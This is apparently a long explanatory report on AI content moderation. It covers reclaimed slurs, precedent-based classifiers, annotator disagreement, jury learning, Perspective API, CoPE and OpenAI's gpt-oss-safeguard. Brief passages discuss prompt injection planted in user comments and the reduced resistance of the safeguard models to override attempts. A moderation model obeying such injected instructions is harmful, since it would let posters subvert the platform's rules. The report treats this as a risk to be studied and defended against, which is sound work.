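| ShieldGemma (Google) | F1 of 0.45, the best of the moderation models | F1 rose to 0.64 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | F1 of 0, because it flagged every reclaimed use | Does not apply |
| *Older service* | | |
| Perspective API (Google) | Near the bottom | Does not apply |

A program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only with added definitions. Systems built for moderation performed about as well as the others.

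A second, longer prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. These definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. For example, "reclamatory", which appears only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in the models' explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. With the short prompt, the explanations for reclaimed uses differed between slurs, with words like "affectionately" for the b-word. With the longer prompt, the explanations for all the slurs used words like "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride".

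Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose, but the model didn't get better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13). F1 rose because most posts in the collection were reclaimed uses and the model had been flagging too many of them. On a forum with more attacks than reclaimed uses, the same statement could do more harm than good.

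The models' errors don't explain all of the disagreement. Chance and colleagues report that the annotators hardly agreed among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word, where 0 again means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, so some of their apparent failure on the n-word may come from labels that other annotators would have given differently. Anyone who labels examples has to decide whose judgement should set the correct label. Nearly half the posts came from DynaHate, a dataset of entries that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, so the collection may be harder to classify than an ordinary feed.

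The annotators assumed that every post had an in-group author, but only the longer prompt told the models to do the same. That prompt also added the definitions, so it is unclear which addition produced the gains. A real platform would often have no statement of the author's identity and no good reason to assume it.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024 and are well behind the models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. But even a better model can't infer a writer's identity from a text that doesn't reveal it. Chance and Chang expect similar trouble with other expressions that depend on the speaker, such as "reading" and "shade" in queer communities, and with slang that changes faster than the systems that interpret it. They suggest automating decisions only in categories where the speaker's identity doesn't matter, and sending the rest to people.

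### Handing a community's rules to a chatbot

Neumann and colleagues, writing in July 2026, also want people to keep making the decisions, but for a different reason, which is how communities govern themselves. They argue that written rules are only part of how a community moderates. Members also discuss edge cases, hear appeals and change their minds about what a word means. These discussions supply much of the context that the rules leave out, and a model given only the rules in a prompt doesn't have them.

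The prompt also doesn't reliably control the model, because a member can write a comment that contains instructions for the model (prompt injection). If the moderators keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, members can't see the rules that the model applies to them. A model also can't take responsibility for a removal. Because it learned from past language, it may lag behind the community's current usage. Neumann and colleagues conclude, in a position paper with no experiment of its own, that models should only assist or supplement human decisions.

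A defender of policy-as-prompt could start from the workload. On a forum with 10,000 comments a day, most comments get no deliberation now, because a volunteer either decides in a few seconds or never sees them. If a model handled the obvious cases, the volunteers would have more time for the discussions that Neumann and colleagues want to protect. The forum could also publish its prompt, record a reason for each removal and let members appeal to a person, which would give members more to contest than an unexplained removal by a tired moderator. Finally, the annotators' disagreement over slurs suggests that members of a community may not have a shared understanding for a model to destroy.

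This is a good reply for obvious cases. Neumann and colleagues accept models as assistants, so the remaining dispute is whether a model may act alone on cases it classifies as clear. That depends on how accurately it identifies which cases are clear.

Mazzoni and Failla provide some evidence from Jev, one of a new type of model called System One models, which read written instructions like a language model but return a choice or a probability instead of text. On Bluesky posts that annotators had marked safe or unsafe, Jev reported confidence of at least 0.8 for 72 per cent of the posts and was right on 94 per cent of those. When it judged comments against the rules of Reddit communities, it was that confident about 41 per cent of them and right on only 68 per cent of those. The defence is therefore weaker for a community's own rules, which are the ones that worry Neumann and colleagues.

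### Deciding from past cases

Moderators' past decisions record some of the judgement that their written rules leave out. A precedent can fill a gap in the rule. For example, once the forum's curators have decided that one gay member may not use a reclaimed slur to humiliate another, that decision can guide the next one. Precedents help less with missing facts, because a past case doesn't show whether a new writer is gay.

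A precedent system stores decided cases and retrieves those most like a new item. It then either counts the retrieved cases' labels as votes or gives the cases to a model to reason from. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a voting system from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote.

1. A model called NoteCap reduces each post to a fixed form: the passages most likely to matter in their original words, the main claim, the topic, the subtopic and the type of expression.
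2. A second model turns this form into an embedding, a list of numbers that places posts with similar meanings near each other.
3. The system retrieves the 16 closest cases from a library of up to 40,000.
4. A retrieved case i votes only if sᵢ ≥ τᵢ, where sᵢ is its similarity to the new post, measured as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and τᵢ is a threshold set for that case. Cases with subtle hostility have higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches.
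5. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a person.

For the forum joke about Quakers arriving like mice, the system might retrieve five earlier jokes, four that the curators allowed and one that they removed. If two of the allowed jokes fall short of their thresholds, they are not counted, and the new joke stays up by two votes to one.

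When the policy changes, moderators search the library for cases that the change affects and relabel them, instead of retraining a model or editing a prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. They then introduced four exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single person and one for legal education that isn't tied to real events or public controversies. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts whose text stayed the same.

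Averaged over the four levels, CaseLaw's precision fell from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent after the change, and its recall from 83.9 to 82.8 per cent. A model fine-tuned on the platform's labelled posts fell from about 77 to 65 per cent on both measures. A model given the written policy but no examples scored only about 50 per cent before the change and 46 per cent after it.

Some of CaseLaw's advantage comes from the test set-up. Its library received the new labels, while a competing method that showed past cases to a model kept the old ones and was bound to get worse. On a working platform, moderators would have to find the affected cases among tens of thousands, and the reported scores don't measure how many they would miss. The method, which Lu and colleagues call training-free, avoids training only for later policy changes, since NoteCap first needed 100,000 annotated posts. They also tested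 it mainly on posts from the company's own network.

### Written rules and precedents tested separately

CaseLaw's voting step doesn't consult the written policy, so its results don't show whether a model should have both rules and precedents. Mazzoni and Failla tested this in October 2026 with Jev and with Laya, an open-source System One model. Each model received the full list of rules alone, and then the list plus the five most similar past decisions. Each time, it had to name the broken rule or say that none was broken. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

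| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule's full test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents helped Jev in all three tests, most on Facebook's policy, where it had to choose among 41 categories of violation. The gain was smaller on the full Reddit test set, perhaps partly because many comments had no past decision available under the right rule.

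Jev did even better in the six large communities when it had the precedents without the written rules, with 72.5 per cent correct. In that condition, however, it could choose only among rules that the retrieved comments had broken, which left it fewer ways to be wrong, so the higher score alone does not justify dropping the rules. On the full test set, the same method was right on 58.3 per cent of comments, mostly because it answered "none" so often. It identified the correct rule for only 26.5 per cent of violations, compared with 43.9 per cent when Jev had both rules and precedents. Choosing between the two versions by overall accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the one that missed more violations.

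### When precedents mislead

Precedents can make a model worse. When Mazzoni and Failla asked Laya whether tweets were offensive, its accuracy fell from 74.5 per cent without examples to 52.9 per cent with five similar labelled tweets. With the examples, it called far more tweets offensive and was worse at ranking offensive tweets above harmless ones, so a higher threshold alone would not have fixed the problem. Majumdar and colleagues had seen similar over-flagging when they gave language models the most similar past decisions from Bluesky.

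Searching for similar examples can retrieve misleading ones. A comment that quotes "Quakers are vermin" to condemn it shares most of its words with the attack. If the library contains many attacks and few condemnations, the search may return only attacks, and the vote will go against the member who objected. NoteCap's field for the type of expression should reduce this risk if it records the condemnation.

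The make-up of the library matters even when every label in it is correct. Lu and colleagues changed the balance of labels in a library of 40,000 cases. The average F1 was 83.8 per cent when each label had the same number of cases, but 69.3 per cent when the most common label had eight times as many as the rarest. Recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6 to 51.4 per cent. The average F1 was similarly low, at 69.5 per cent, when near-duplicates made up three quarters of the library. A forum that saves every decision will end up with an unbalanced, repetitive library, because most comments are harmless and many attacks repeat the same few insults. The library also needs to be large, since a balanced one of 1,000 cases reached an average F1 of only 64.0 per cent.

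Old decisions also include old mistakes. If the forum used a word filter in its first years that deleted every reclaimed slur, its records contain hundreds of removals that the present rule would not allow. A voting system would count each of them as a vote to remove the next such comment. Mazzoni and Failla point out that tracking where precedents come from makes this risk visible but does not remove it. The curators would have to review those cases under the current rule before counting any of them as votes.

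## Labelling examples when reviewers disagree

To review old removals under the current rule, the curators have to decide how the rule applies to each one. Those decisions are labels. Even if its model can take the policy as a prompt, the forum needs comments with agreed labels to calculate the model's precision and recall, compare two wordings of the prompt or choose a threshold. Labelling also settles what the policy means, because curators who label the same comment differently have to agree on an answer.

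### Making a reference set

A reference set is a small collection of cases, labelled by the people who wrote the policy, that a platform uses to test reviewers and models. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at Meta, describes how such labels are produced. Policy makers first label a few hundred representative cases, which define the correct answers. Policy teams then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred labels a week. These labels often need several rounds of correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes months and costs at least ten times as much.

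At 300 labels a week, 20,000 labels would take more than a year, which explains the interest in methods that train on few labels.

The choice of cases also matters, because a random sample of 400 forum comments would contain about four violations, too few to measure recall. When Vys labelled more than 1,100 items against its two policies on teenage self-harm, it included extra cases that called for removal.

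This makes recall easier to measure but inflates precision, which depends on prevalence. On a reference set with equal numbers of violations and harmless comments, the forum's classifier would have precision above 99 per cent, compared with 60 per cent on a normal day, so the curators have to recalculate precision using the real prevalence.

### Errors, unclear rules and different values

Two annotators labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts for Majumdar and colleagues and initially disagreed on 31, more than the roughly 27 that turned out to be violations. They settled 21 of these disagreements by discussion, which also led them to refine the guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other 10.

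Disagreements can have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | On the forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A tired reviewer notices "vermin" and marks the comment that condemns the insult as an attack. | Label the comment again. |
| Ambiguous rule | Reviewers treat "like mice" differently because the guideline doesn't mention jokes. | Rewrite the rule, then relabel the comments it affects. |
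| Different values | Reviewers understand the rule and the joke in the same way, but one finds it contemptuous and another finds it harmless. | Decide whose view counts. |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) gives a similar list, based on 132 publications and ten interviews, and adds two causes. An item may lack necessary information, like the birdseed comment without its thread, or the annotators may be the wrong ones, such as a language model standing in for the users whose preferences a platform wants to know.

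For differences of values, they suggest improving the instructions. The forum could tell reviewers that comparing people to animals is always degrading, and reviewers would agree more often. But the curators would have decided whose view counts by writing that instruction.

Treating every disagreement as carelessness can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting many annotators' work and refusing to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, replacement annotators would disagree just as much.

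The forum could separate the causes in three steps:

1. Give reviewers the same comments again after a few weeks, without their earlier answers. A reviewer who changes an answer either made a mistake or was unsure.
2. Ask reviewers with stable answers which words and which question in the prompt decided the matter. If they understood the guideline differently, rewrite it and have them label the comments again.
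3. See whether they still disagree under the clearer rule. If they do, and especially if the split follows the groups they belong to, they probably differ in values.

Few researchers measure whether annotators agree with themselves. Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research did so. Finding and repairing unclear guidelines before the main labelling is more common. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes doing this with about 50 pilot samples before five people label each item independently.

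Reviewers' reasons can help to rule out misreading as the cause of a disagreement. The annotators of HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, labelled each post and highlighted the words behind their decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that pairs who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as pairs who agreed (an average overlap of 0.586 against 0.568, on a scale from 0 to 1). Inattentive readers would be unlikely to pick out the same words. But the annotators may have had different ideas of where offensive language becomes hateful, and the overlap doesn't show whether that was because the rule was unclear or because their values differed.

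How disagreement changes over time can also hint at its cause. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes annotators of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, who confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout the project. The researchers attribute this to indirect wording in the texts. Confusion between all pairs of labels rose in later batches, which the researchers attribute partly to annotators labelling without much thought.

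It is hard to say how common each cause is. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators sort their own disagreements about what 47 English Reddit comments implied. Errors accounted for 2 to 21 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. Many other disagreements were only apparent, because the annotators accepted each other's answers as equally correct. Most of the rest came from different interpretations that the annotators considered valid. The sample is small and contains only comments that the annotators had agreed were toxic or not toxic, so it probably leaves out the most contested ones.

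### What an agreement score can show

Reviewers who flag almost nothing will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, the statistic from the audit of reclaimed slurs, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label.

Suppose two forum reviewers label 1,000 random comments. Each flags 30, including 15 that both flag. They agree on 97 per cent of the comments, but would agree on 0.03² + 0.97², or about 94 per cent, by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) traces this problem of high agreement with low kappa to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti. If the reviewers also agreed on 97 per cent of a reference set in which each flagged half the comments, chance agreement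 would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.94. The forum therefore shouldn't compare a kappa from random comments with one from a set that contains extra violations.

Kappa also doesn't show who is wrong, or in which direction. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with crowd labels on 1.25 million comments under news articles, and reports a kappa of 0.25. The model flagged 65 per cent of the comments that the crowd had labelled toxic and 19 per cent of the others. These figures imply that the crowd labelled about 8 per cent of the comments toxic, while the model flagged 22 per cent. A news site's curators would need to know about this over-flagging.

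Even perfect agreement does not prove that labels are correct, since reviewers can share a misunderstanding. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees knew this but often aimed for high agreement because the peer reviewers of their papers expected it.

### What a majority vote discards

Platforms and researchers commonly collect several labels for each item and keep the majority label. A three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a unanimous one, and the result can depend on who was asked.

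Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would call a post a violation. If a is the share of the panel that belongs to group A, the expected share of votes for "violation" is 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a). The last column shows how often most of five reviewers, drawn at random from a large pool with the same mix, would vote "violation".

| Make-up of the panel | Votes for "violation" | Majority label | Chance that five random reviewers choose "violation" |
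|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth A | 28% | Allowed | 14% |
| Half A | 40% | Allowed | 32% |
| Four fifths A | 52% | Violation | 54% |

The majority label changes once group A makes up more than three quarters of the panel, even though nobody has changed their mind. When the panel is split evenly between the groups, the label is "allowed" even though most of group A disagrees. A model that learns only from the majority label cannot detect this.

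### Comparing a model with individual opinions

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions instead of how often its decisions match the majority label. To avoid counting careless mistakes as opinions, the method estimates each person's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

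1. Take the cases where an annotator labelled the same comment twice, and calculate the share r in which the two answers differ. Comments with similar levels of disagreement are pooled, because few have enough repeated labels.
2. Calculate f, the chance that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label, so r = 2f(1 − f) and f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
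3. Correct the observed vote. If p is the share who said "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − f)/(1 − 2f).
4. Compare the classifier's decision with labels drawn from this corrected split.

In one example, six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. On comments with a similar split, 29.1 per cent of repeated answers differed, so f, the chance that an answer differs from the annotator's stable view, is about 0.176. Correcting for this raises the share who consider the comment toxic from 60 to about 65 per cent, and a classifier that calls it toxic would agree with that share of people.

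Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, each labelled by four to ten people. The best published model had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. They then tested a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, which would score 1.0 against majority labels. It scored 0.73 against individual opinions. Its recall was 49 per cent, which means that about half of the stable judgements that a comment was toxic had been outvoted.

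Carelessness explains little of the drop, since correcting for unstable answers raised the score only from 0.70 to 0.73. The 0.73 applies to a classifier that gives a single yes or no for each comment, and one with graded scores could rank comments better. Some annotators may have disagreed because they consistently understood "toxic" differently, not because their values differed, and a clearer rule could change that. The method also counts a decision as wrong for an annotator who leaned the other way but would have accepted it.

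### Choosing the panel

When reviewers disagree about a comment, the platform still has to remove it or leave it up. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let moderators choose whose opinions should determine the result. They used 107,620 comments with five labels each, from 17,280 annotators who had reported details such as their race, gender and politics. Their model combines a language model with a recommender system to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment.

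A moderator specifies characteristics for the twelve seats on a jury, for example three Black women and two conservatives. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. The seats can also depend on the comment, so the forum could reserve four for Quakers when a comment is about them, if enough of its annotators were Quakers and willing to say so.

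On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. For Black annotators, the jury model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65. A version of the jury model given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so people within a group differed considerably.

Gordon and colleagues then recruited 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform. They could analyse the choices of 16. The juries' share of non-white members was 2.9 times the original dataset's. On average, the juries changed about 14 per cent of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The annotators had disagreed more about the comments on which the decision changed (46 per cent of pairs) than about the others (37 per cent).

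The changed decisions aren't necessarily better, and some may not be due to the make-up of the juries. The jury model also predicted the existing annotators' average rating more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so it would probably have changed some decisions even with the original mix of annotators.

Later researchers have mainly improved the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a model that matches or beats jury learning and trains about twice as fast. Its advantage was largest on safety judgements with low agreement, and it did about as well as existing methods on toxicity. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a model that also accounts for which group a comment targets, so it can learn, for example, that women and men disagree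 more about insults to women than about other insults.

Tests of models have changed too. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), recent competitions compare a model's predicted split of opinion with the actual split and score its predictions for individual annotators. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) examines whether disagreement among AI agents can identify the comments people disagree about most, so that a platform can send them to human reviewers.

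A cheaper option is to replace the panel with several language models. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that models labelling posts about US elections agreed with each other more than human annotators did, and presents this as a sign of stable labelling. But it also found that the human annotators' demographics affected their labels, so a panel of models could agree on a label when the people it replaces would disagree.

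### The policy author or the affected community

Meta treats the policy makers' labels as correct, while the audit of reclaimed slurs used labels from members of the targeted groups. If the two kinds of label conflict, a platform has to choose which to use.

The first argument for labelling by the policy author's reading is that it is fairer to people whose comments may be removed. Members can read the published rule, but they can't know what a panel will find offensive. Whoever hears an appeal can also check the decision against the text. Communities disagree internally too, as the annotators of reclaimed slurs did, so "the community's reading" may only be the reading of those who took part. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position and to escape blame. Whoever selects the jurors could also exclude a relevant group or choose people who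 share a prejudice.

The argument for relying on the affected community is that its members may recognise attacks that a policy author misses. A policy team is itself a small panel, and its members may agree because they have similar backgrounds. The ordinary classifier had a larger error for Black annotators, which shows that a single standard can fit some groups much worse than others. Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement over such language reflects people's social position and experience, and that researchers should select annotators deliberately instead of averaging out their differences.

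Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of labels. The author's labels are the right test of whether a model applies the written rule, while the community's labels are better evidence of whether the rule protects the people it was meant to. The forum should therefore store the two sets separately. If Quakers consistently call a kind of joke degrading and the guideline allows it, changing the reference labels would only penalise the model for following the guideline. The curators should instead change the guideline, or keep it and explain why.

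The two readings can't be separated for one sentence of the forum's rule. That sentence lets members of a group use terms "that the group has reclaimed", so even the policy's author has to ask the group which terms those are.

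## Training a classifier to follow the policy

The forum can use its labelled comments to test someone else's model or to train its own. Platforms get a working classifier in three main ways. They can train a model on labels for fixed categories such as "insult" and "threat". They can use a model that its developer trained to apply any policy in the prompt. Or they can take a model that reasons in writing before it answers and train it further on their own cases with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The choice determines where the policy is stored, which affects how hard it is to change and how curators trace a mistake.

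| Route | Where the policy resides | What a policy change costs | How to trace an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | In the training labels and, through them, in the model's internal numbers | New labels and retraining | Look for patterns in the training data, if the developer shares it |
| Any supplied policy | In the prompt | An edit and a new test on the reference set | Change a sentence of the policy and see whether the decision changes |
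| Reinforcement learning on one platform's cases | Partly in the prompt and partly in the model's internal numbers | An edit, and probably new expert labels and more training | Read the model's reasoning, then test whether it determined the decision |

### Fixed categories and the end of Perspective API

A classifier with fixed categories is never given the policy. According to OpenAI, it has to infer the rule from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from those labelled safe.

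The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website sends it a comment and receives a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that it is used almost two billion times a day. The service will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for standalone tools of this kind and offers users no direct help moving to another.

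The labels behind Perspective API's scores did not match its published definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that annotators could apply the label if either condition held. If a forum's curators chose the service because they agreed with the definition, they would therefore have been using a broader one. They also couldn't have added an exception for members who quote an insult to condemn it.

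An early version of the service gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, the Jigsaw team had already checked the raters' labels for accuracy. A second audit showed that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic and correctly labeled. The data contained too few harmless comments with the same terms, so the model learned to treat the terms as signs of toxicity. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compares the first version, which did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", with a fifth version that treated such terms more evenly after Jigsaw's corrections.

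Outsiders can't always trace an error this way. Jigsaw published training data and its own evaluations, but did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Researchers can't explain this gap without documentation of the annotators and their work.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. Hartmann and colleagues report this as a net fall of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) shows that if researchers kept the published scores for the prompts but scored a language model's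 replies with the current version, the language model could look less toxic than it was. On a forum with a fixed threshold, a similar update would reduce removals without any decision by the curators.

Newer systems can have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories and that its model may change while keeping the same name. Models that take a policy as a prompt let the platform choose the definition, but platforms don't keep better records of their prompts than Jigsaw kept of its models. The forum can avoid this by storing the prompt and model versions with every decision.

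### Training on policies that contradict each other

CoPE is the classifier from Zentropi, the company Willner co-founded. In *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues trained it on items that appear many times with different policies and different correct labels. For example, a comment that compares Quakers to mice violates a policy against all animal comparisons but not a policy against threats alone. A model that had learned only a general sense of what is hateful would get one of the two wrong.

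1. The researchers wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales.
2. A language model reworded each policy without changing its meaning.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labelled the same items under both wordings. The researchers read the items on which the labels differed and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly matched, and call the method binocular labelling.
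4. They wrote four stricter or more permissive variants of each policy. In some areas they also made small changes to each variant, such as dropping one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per area.
5. They used the resulting combinations of policy, item and label to fine-tune Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The finished model returns only a 0 or a 1.

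They compared the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The forum's classifier, with 60 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall, would have an F1 of 0.72. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low, so a model can't get a good score by flagging everything.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
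| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark (Ethos) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

These are good results for such a small model, though GPT-4o dates from 2024. The test policies were new to CoPE but were variants of its training policies, and most labels came from SafetyKit, with corrections by the researchers. On the outside benchmark, CoPE only equalled GPT-4o. The researchers also describe their policies as clear enough for people to agree on, but people might still disagree, because binocular labelling measures whether one AI tool gives consistent labels under two wordings.

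CoPE has been tested only in English and gives no explanations. The researchers also left out criteria that depend on the author's intentions or on information outside the text. The forum's prompt is mostly about what is stated in a comment, so it should suit CoPE, but a rule that depended on whether a joke expresses contempt probably would not.

### How OpenAI trained a model to reason from a policy

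OpenAI first trained an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by giving it policies and items to label and rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. The company describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open-weight version of this approach, meaning that anyone can download and run the model. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each prompt contained several policies and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model was right on 46.3 per cent of items and the smaller one on 43.6 per cent. The gpt-oss models from which OpenAI developed them scored about 32 per cent, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 per cent. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores suggest, because one mistake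 fails the whole item. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, 46.3 per cent would correspond to about 86 per cent accuracy on each policy. On two public benchmarks, one tested with OpenAI's internal policies and the other with a short prompt adapted from them, F1 was between 0.79 and 0.83.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16 per cent of the total in some of OpenAI's recent launches. For subjects such as self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the items they select to the model that reads the policy. This first filter still uses fixed categories, and any item it misses never reaches the reasoning model.

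The extra training may have made the models worse at resisting users' attempts to override the system's instructions. In chat tests of such attempts, the larger model resisted in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for its predecessor. The smaller model resisted in 51 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI did not design the models for chat, but the same weakness could make prompt injection in comments easier.

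### Changing the rule to see whether the model reads it

A model could get a high F1 without using the policy's text. Most comments that break the forum's rule would break almost any rule on hate speech, so a general notion of harm could be enough to classify them. To test whether the model uses the text, the curators have to change the rule and keep the comment the same.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took items that violated a policy and deleted only the rule that each item broke, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its answer in 64 per cent of cases, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its answer in only 36 per cent. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy also fell from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent when the researchers reordered the rules. They conclude that specialised training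 had weakened the model's ability to reason about a policy, though the two models also differ in size.

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) is a model that must identify the violated rule when it flags an item. It reasons in internal states instead of written words, which makes it about eleven times as fast as a comparable model that reasons in text.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested LPG and other detectors on regulatory cases. LPG correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91 to 95 per cent of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. They call this failure rule blindness. Detectors with fixed categories cannot avoid it because they never receive the rule.

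The researchers also built a benchmark that combines two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer. A version for the forum might look like this.

| Comment | Rule forbids insults about religion and allows insults about chess | Rule forbids insults about chess and allows insults about religion |
|---|---|---|
| "Quakers are idiots." | Violates | Allowed |
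| "You play chess like an idiot." | Allowed | Violates |

A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer in both columns, so it gets exactly half right. Sadhu and colleagues report that every fast detector they tested showed rule blindness and that step-by-step reasoning avoided it. For now, a platform may have to accept slower decisions if it wants the rule to determine them.

The available data may be part of the cause. In four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a program that only counted words and never saw the policy could solve the task. One of the four is DynaBench, which Li and colleagues used in training LPG. A model trained on such data can score well without learning to use the policy.

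CoPE's contradictory examples should guard against this, but Chakrabarti and colleagues report F1 scores, not how often decisions change when the policy does. Neither group of researchers ran its rule-change tests on CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images, keeping the picture the same and changing the policy so that the correct decision reverses. The forum could run its own test by removing the comparison to vermin from its definition of "degrade" and resubmitting fifty comments that only this clause forbids. The decisions on nearly all fifty should change to ALLOW, while plain slurs should remain violations.

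### Reinforcement learning on one platform's cases

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* describes how Meta's researchers trained open Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three of the company's moderation tasks. The prompt contains the policy and the item, and can also include account details such as country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes its reasoning, then gives its answers in a fixed format.

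The researchers used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. ("Policy" in this name is the technical term for how a model chooses its output and has nothing to do with moderation rules.) For each case, training works like this:

1. The model writes N answers to the same prompt.
2. Each answer i receives a reward Rᵢ.
3. The program compares each reward with the group's average:

   Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

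   where μ is the mean of the group's rewards, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. The model's internal numbers shift so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A become less likely.

The quantity that training tries to increase is

(1/N) Σ clip(ρᵢ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) Aᵢ,

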